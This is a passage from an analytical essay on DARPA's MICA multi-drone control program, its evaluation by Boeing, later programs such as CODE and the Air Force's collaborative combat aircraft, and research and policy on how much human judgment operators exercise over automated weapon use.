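They put 21 of their 38 drones into two waves against the command centers. Nine drones in the first wave would find the missile sites, and twelve in the second would clear a path and attack. Another eleven, in two teams, would hunt for mobile missile launchers, and the last six would protect the base. The MICA controllers instead started with the known targets and divided them among teams. Corman and colleagues saw little connection between the overall objective and the makeup of each team.

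Corman and colleagues concluded from the visit that future controllers need an overall battle strategy. Their own controller's results give this some support, since Boeing had focused it on the command centers and it was the only controller tested in St. Louis that destroyed them. But they lacked the resources to run the officers' plan, so their confidence that it would have worked is only an opinion. A good opening plan also doesn't show how well people would have adjusted once the enemy reacted.

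The visit was also supposed to produce an estimate of how many people the officers would need to plan and run the campaign with existing tools. Corman and colleagues describe the plan in detail but give no such number, so there is no baseline for judging how much labor MICA would have saved.

### Was the problem too hard?

Several of the researchers complained that the Challenge Problem was impossible because the enemy's air defenses were too strong for the drones they had. Boeing replied that its own controller had made steady progress against the full problem without jamming, although the problem was designed so that an attack with few losses would require jamming. Boeing also cited a controller from the University of California, Santa Barbara, which combined cooperative jamming with control of the angle at which each drone faced enemy radar. According to Corman and colleagues, that work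 showed a significant advantage for the drones, but they give no figures.

Boeing's reply refutes the claim that no software could make progress, but it is weaker evidence that the problem was fair. At five drones lost for every three enemy assets destroyed, a force of 38 drones would be gone after destroying about 23 assets. Boeing expected much lower losses once its controller could use jamming, but it never finished that work.

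Boeing was also judging the research teams' controllers against its own, although DARPA had barred the builder of the test platform from bidding to develop controllers. Boeing had spent 18 months developing its controller against a simulation and an enemy that it had also written. Its engineers knew better than anyone which reports mattered and that the command centers were the key to the air defenses. Boeing had planned to rewrite the Challenge Problem before the main experiments so that nobody would benefit from having tuned software to the old version. The last version of the simulation that Corman and colleagues list predates this change, so Boeing's controller apparently kept its advantage.

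The findings about ignored warnings and repeated replanning are more trustworthy than the ranking. Logs and software behavior support them, and both problems would be faults in any air campaign against an enemy that reacts.

### The contractors' claims

Some of the contractors describe their work much more favorably. Charles River Analytics writes that its display, used with Draper's control algorithms, lets one person supervise more vehicles, with the "net result" that more time-sensitive targets are destroyed and fewer operators are needed. The company gives no test data. Boeing tested this combination, and its results contradict the claim about targets, at least for the version Draper submitted. The claim about operators may be true, but nobody reported an experiment that could confirm it.

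Thrun and colleagues report more cautiously that they demonstrated their methods in a laboratory and on Boeing's simulation, and that their planner could work within the planning cycle of a team of ten or more drones. This is compatible with Boeing's findings, because a planner can be fast enough for ten drones and still lose them all, and because the Carnegie Mellon team did not submit a controller for the final tests. Its software could react automatically to newly discovered threats, which might have helped with the worst fault Boeing found in the other two controllers.

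## 2004-2026: successor programs, collaborative combat aircraft and human control of weapons

### The contractors after MICA

Several MICA contractors kept working on how one person could direct many drones, but nobody seems to have documented MICA's software being used in a later system.

SIFT, which helped design the playbook, has the clearest connection to a successor program. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps* (2016) lists SIFT among eight companies in Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a program to let one person command a team of drones even when an enemy is jamming their communications. SIFT had a Phase 1 contract and was to assist the Phase 2 prime contractors, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. The playbook may have influenced CODE, but there is no proof that it did, because DARPA didn't describe what SIFT built.

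CODE put the planning software on the drones, which were to share data and negotiate assignments with each other. The MICA controllers that Boeing tested could not do this. The commander also got more say over the plan. In DARPA's example, the commander circles a few drones on the display, names them as a group, circles part of the map and tells the group to search it. The software divides the search among those drones and gives their old jobs to the rest of the team. Boeing's engineers had wanted something close to this in MICA. Rules set before the mission determine whether a new plan starts immediately or waits for approval, so the same software can run with or without a person's consent.

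DARPA planned to begin with one or two real aircraft and work up to six. In November 2018 it announced the results of a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where a commander gave objectives to up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. The drones searched for targets behind simulated air defenses and continued the mission as last instructed when they lost contact with the commander. The total of 30 vehicles matched the number in MICA's goal for 2005. Like MICA's test in October 2002, this was a demonstration, and it provides little evidence of how often the drones would fail or how well the commander understood what they were doing.

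Charles River Analytics moved on to larger forces that mixed crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016), in *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, describe a design in which every aircraft can help manage the mission and team leaders can delegate authority. They want operators to see what the automation is about to do and be able to redirect it. They warn of a "double-bind" in which a person is responsible for the outcome but the software has the authority to act. DARPA's Distributed Battle Management program paid for part of the work. The paper sets out a way to evaluate such systems but gives no results, and it doesn't mention MICA.

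ALPHATECH, which BAE Systems had absorbed by 2005, developed a system that resembles MICA work but has no known link to the program. Wohletz (2005), in *Multi-vehicle Mission Control System (M2CS) Overview*, describes a hierarchical controller that turned team tactics into synchronized routes and produced new plans for large scenarios in about five seconds. It was also meant to avoid unnecessary changes of plan, which had been a serious problem in Draper's controller. BAE adapted it for Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems, the program that took over DARPA's UCAV work. Wohletz names DARPA as a customer but not MICA, and ALPHATECH does not appear among the known MICA teams. Several groups were working on the same planning problem at the time, and a hierarchy is an obvious way to approach it.

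### How many drones one person can supervise

MICA ended without measuring its operators' performance, but other researchers ran experiments that did. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared studies of one person supervising several vehicles and recorded the largest number of vehicles that the person controlled effectively in each. They separated three jobs: keeping a vehicle in stable flight, navigating it, and managing the mission. Software kept the vehicles in stable flight in every study.

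| Vehicles in the simulation | The person's part | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, without aids | Navigates and makes all mission decisions | 1 |
| Small drones, with an autopilot | Makes all mission decisions | 2 |
| Drones, in studies by Ruff and colleagues | Approves proposals for the mission | 4 |
| UCAVs, in a study by Dunlap | Accepts or rejects each plan, or offers another | 4 |
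| UCAVs attacking air defenses | Chooses among options or approves one | 5 |
| Search munitions | Sets high-level goals, approves or vetoes | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles in flight | Approves mission decisions only | 12 |

Cummings and colleagues conclude that one person can manage four or five vehicles when the software needs consent for mission decisions and some help with navigation. They link higher numbers, between eight and twelve, to management by exception, in which the software acts unless the person vetoes it in time. Their own table only partly supports that link. In the Tomahawk study, the operator still had to approve mission decisions, but unlike in the other studies, the vehicles needed no help with navigation. Relieving the operator of navigation may therefore matter as much as removing the need for approval. Missiles also leave the operator less to manage because they don't return.

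These limits are rough. Every study used a simulation, and in most of them experts judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable. Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards. Except in a study of air traffic control, each operator managed a single type of vehicle, whereas MICA's force mixed sensing and attack drones. In one model that counted fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number of UCAVs was between two and four, and performance got much worse beyond about five. MICA's goal of 1:5 was therefore about the most aircraft one person could manage while still approving plans. Its goal of 1:30 was two and a half times the largest number in any of these studies.

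Requiring a person to approve plans doesn't guarantee that the person checks them. In Dunlap's experiments the software's proposals were usually right, and operators got used to accepting them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. At higher levels of automation, the drones attacked more objects that were not targets. Giving the person only a veto can be an even weaker check. During the Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to Cummings and colleagues, the crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice, the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training.

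The more drones one person controls, the less time there is for each firing decision. If each drone needs one such decision every ten minutes, an operator has two minutes per decision with five drones and 20 seconds with 30. Twenty seconds is not much more than the Patriot crews had, and it assumes the operator does nothing else.

More recent figures come from officials and manufacturers rather than published experiments. In January 2025 Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said at an online event that one fighter could direct more drones than the service had expected. Earlier plans had ranged from two to five. The new number is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Lockheed Martin's chief executive said an F-35 could direct up to eight. Neither said what the pilot had to approve,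 how hard the mission was or how many mistakes the pilot made, so it is unclear how difficult it would be to direct eight drones.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force is now buying collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. On June 17, 2026, it awarded production contracts for two models, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The service wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Trevithick's *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026) reported that the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032.

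The price is classified, but Col. Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter purchases, says it meets the goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or under about $30 million per aircraft. The program has had at least one serious accident, the crash of an FQ-42 prototype shortly after takeoff in April 2026. General Atomics' test flights stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

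#### Software from a different supplier

The Air Force buys the aircraft and much of their software separately. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that Helfrich distinguishes flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which carries out tactics and tasks. Engineers can change the mission software without altering the safety-critical flight controls. Mission autonomy does much of the work that a controller did in MICA.

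The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of software standards that the government owns and every supplier must follow, allows one company's autonomy software to fly on another's aircraft. In early 2026 Collins Aerospace's software was flying on General Atomics' prototype and Shield AI's software on Anduril's, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Six companies can now sell mission autonomy to the program. Three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) have funding for the first of two six-month contests, and the Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027.

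MICA also had a common platform, but only in simulation, and operators' opinions had no effect. Under the CCA contracts, a supplier collects its full license fee only if its software provides what operators need in combat, so ignoring their opinions is expensive.

#### Orders from the cockpit

On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, a drone standing in for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In early October 2026, an Air Force F-22 pilot took control of an actual CCA, the YFQ-44A prototype of the FQ-44, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026). *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026), citing the Air Force's announcement, reports that the pilot gave high-level tactical orders to a single drone,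 whose onboard software interpreted them and flew simulated mission tasks.

In November several CCAs flew in formation for the first time and practiced tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, using Shield AI's Hivemind software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). This is evidence that the drones can work together, but it doesn't show how many a fighter pilot can manage. The only ratio reported from the October flight is 1:1.

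The pilot also has a harder job than MICA's operator because the pilot must fly a fighter as well. TWZ, a defense news site, notes doubts about whether a tablet suits a single-seat combat jet. The officers on Cantwell's panel said that pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less data after many repetitions, especially in simulators. The panel took this as growing trust and may be right, but pilots with automation bias would also ask for less data. Distinguishing the two would require deliberately giving pilots wrong plans and counting how many they catch.

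| | MICA controllers, as Boeing tested them | CCA, as publicly described by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator ratio | Goals of 1:5 and 1:30, never measured with operators | 1:1 in the October 2026 flight; planned ratio classified |
| Tasking | Operator entered target values or chose preset rules | Pilot gives high-level orders |
| Local reaction | Neither controller acted on threat warnings | Onboard software carries out orders and tactics; its response to an attack is not public |
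| Plan editing | Operator could not change one drone's target | Early users wanted detailed control; what the final display allows is not public |

None of the Air Force announcements or news reports on CCA credits MICA. Helfrich credited the program's quick start to Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory project. CCA resembles MICA in some ways, but the resemblances do not show that it learned from MICA. The Air Force calls the F-22 pilot a "quarterback", and Miller and colleagues used the same comparison for their playbook in 2002, but Americans use the word for almost anyone who directs a team. Kunkel also said that CCA had needed only simple algorithms with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in", and a simple auction outperformed the research controllers in Boeing's simulation, but simple methods can succeed in both cases independently.

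### Who decides to fire

A YFQ-44A fired a missile for the first time in July 2026. The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The flight therefore tested the weapon's release and the link to the operator, but not whether anyone could tell a real target from a civilian aircraft.

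In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and says the decision to release one belongs "exclusively" to a human operator. In the same announcement, Gen. Dale White, who oversees major weapons programs, praises the drone's ability to carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the pilot approves a particular shot and the software handles the steps that follow. But "parameters" could also mean an area, a time and a type of target within which the software chooses what to shoot. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about the difference between these two arrangements.

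#### The American standard

The main US policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. That version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while semi-autonomous ones generally don't.

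The lesser-known provisions require developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The operator's display must be understandable to trained people and clearly show what the system is doing.

#### The UN talks and the US-China statements

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a result. Its 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the term the United States uses, with "control", which supporters of a treaty prefer. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly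 backed further work by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, but such votes create no binding rules.

The United States and China addressed human control of military AI in November 2026, after their presidents met in Shenzhen. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither version specifies what the person must know or do, so someone who presses a button every 20 seconds would count as involved.

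#### The case for a binding rule, and against it

Supporters of a treaty usually ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no settled definition, but it commonly means that a person must understand the target and its surroundings, have time to think, and be able to stop or change the attack. The experiments on automation bias are good evidence for such a requirement, because they show that people can approve a machine's recommendation without properly judging it. Militaries also have an incentive to give each operator more drones, which lowers staffing costs but leaves less attention for each decision. A treaty would be harder to abandon than a department's own directive, which the department can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient, and it would bind other countries that joined.

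Opponents argue that the right amount of control depends on the weapon. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles may have only seconds, and a rule written for planned air strikes could get them killed. They add that the law of war already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets, whatever weapon they use. If a drone needs a person's approval for each shot, an enemy can also stop it from firing by jamming its link, and CODE was meant to keep drones useful when that happens.

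"Meaningful" is vague, as some opponents also complain, but "appropriate" is no clearer. Verification is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but in a system like CODE a setting determines whether the aircraft wait for approval or act alone, and a country could show inspectors one setting and fight with the other. This weakens the case for relying on a treaty to restrain an enemy. It is a much weaker objection to a country binding its own forces, since its own testers and courts could examine the software and mission logs.

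#### Applying the standards to MICA

None of these policies or proposals discusses MICA, so applying them to the program is a matter of analysis. MICA's two displays are a useful test case because they gave the operator different powers and both fell short.

Iterativity's operator could not approve new plans. If the software gave an armed drone a new target and the drone attacked it without separate approval, the system would count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive and would normally need senior review. Draper's operator could approve or reject each new plan. If the plan named every target, the operator arguably selected them all by accepting it, and the system might count as semi-autonomous.

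That button gave the operator little real control, because Draper's requests for approval didn't show what had changed on the battlefield and the operator couldn't reject one target without rejecting the whole plan. To meet a standard of meaningful human control, Draper's display would probably have needed to include an explanation of the proposed attack and let the operator remove individual targets.

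Draper's controller would also have had trouble meeting the American directive. The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels", is loose enough that a commander could defend the approval button. The requirements for clear feedback and realistic testing are harder to get around, and a controller that ignored threat warnings and never checked the rules of engagement should have failed them. For CCA, the equivalent evidence would be how often pilots catch a bad target while flying a fighter and managing several drones. The Air Force has not published any such figures.
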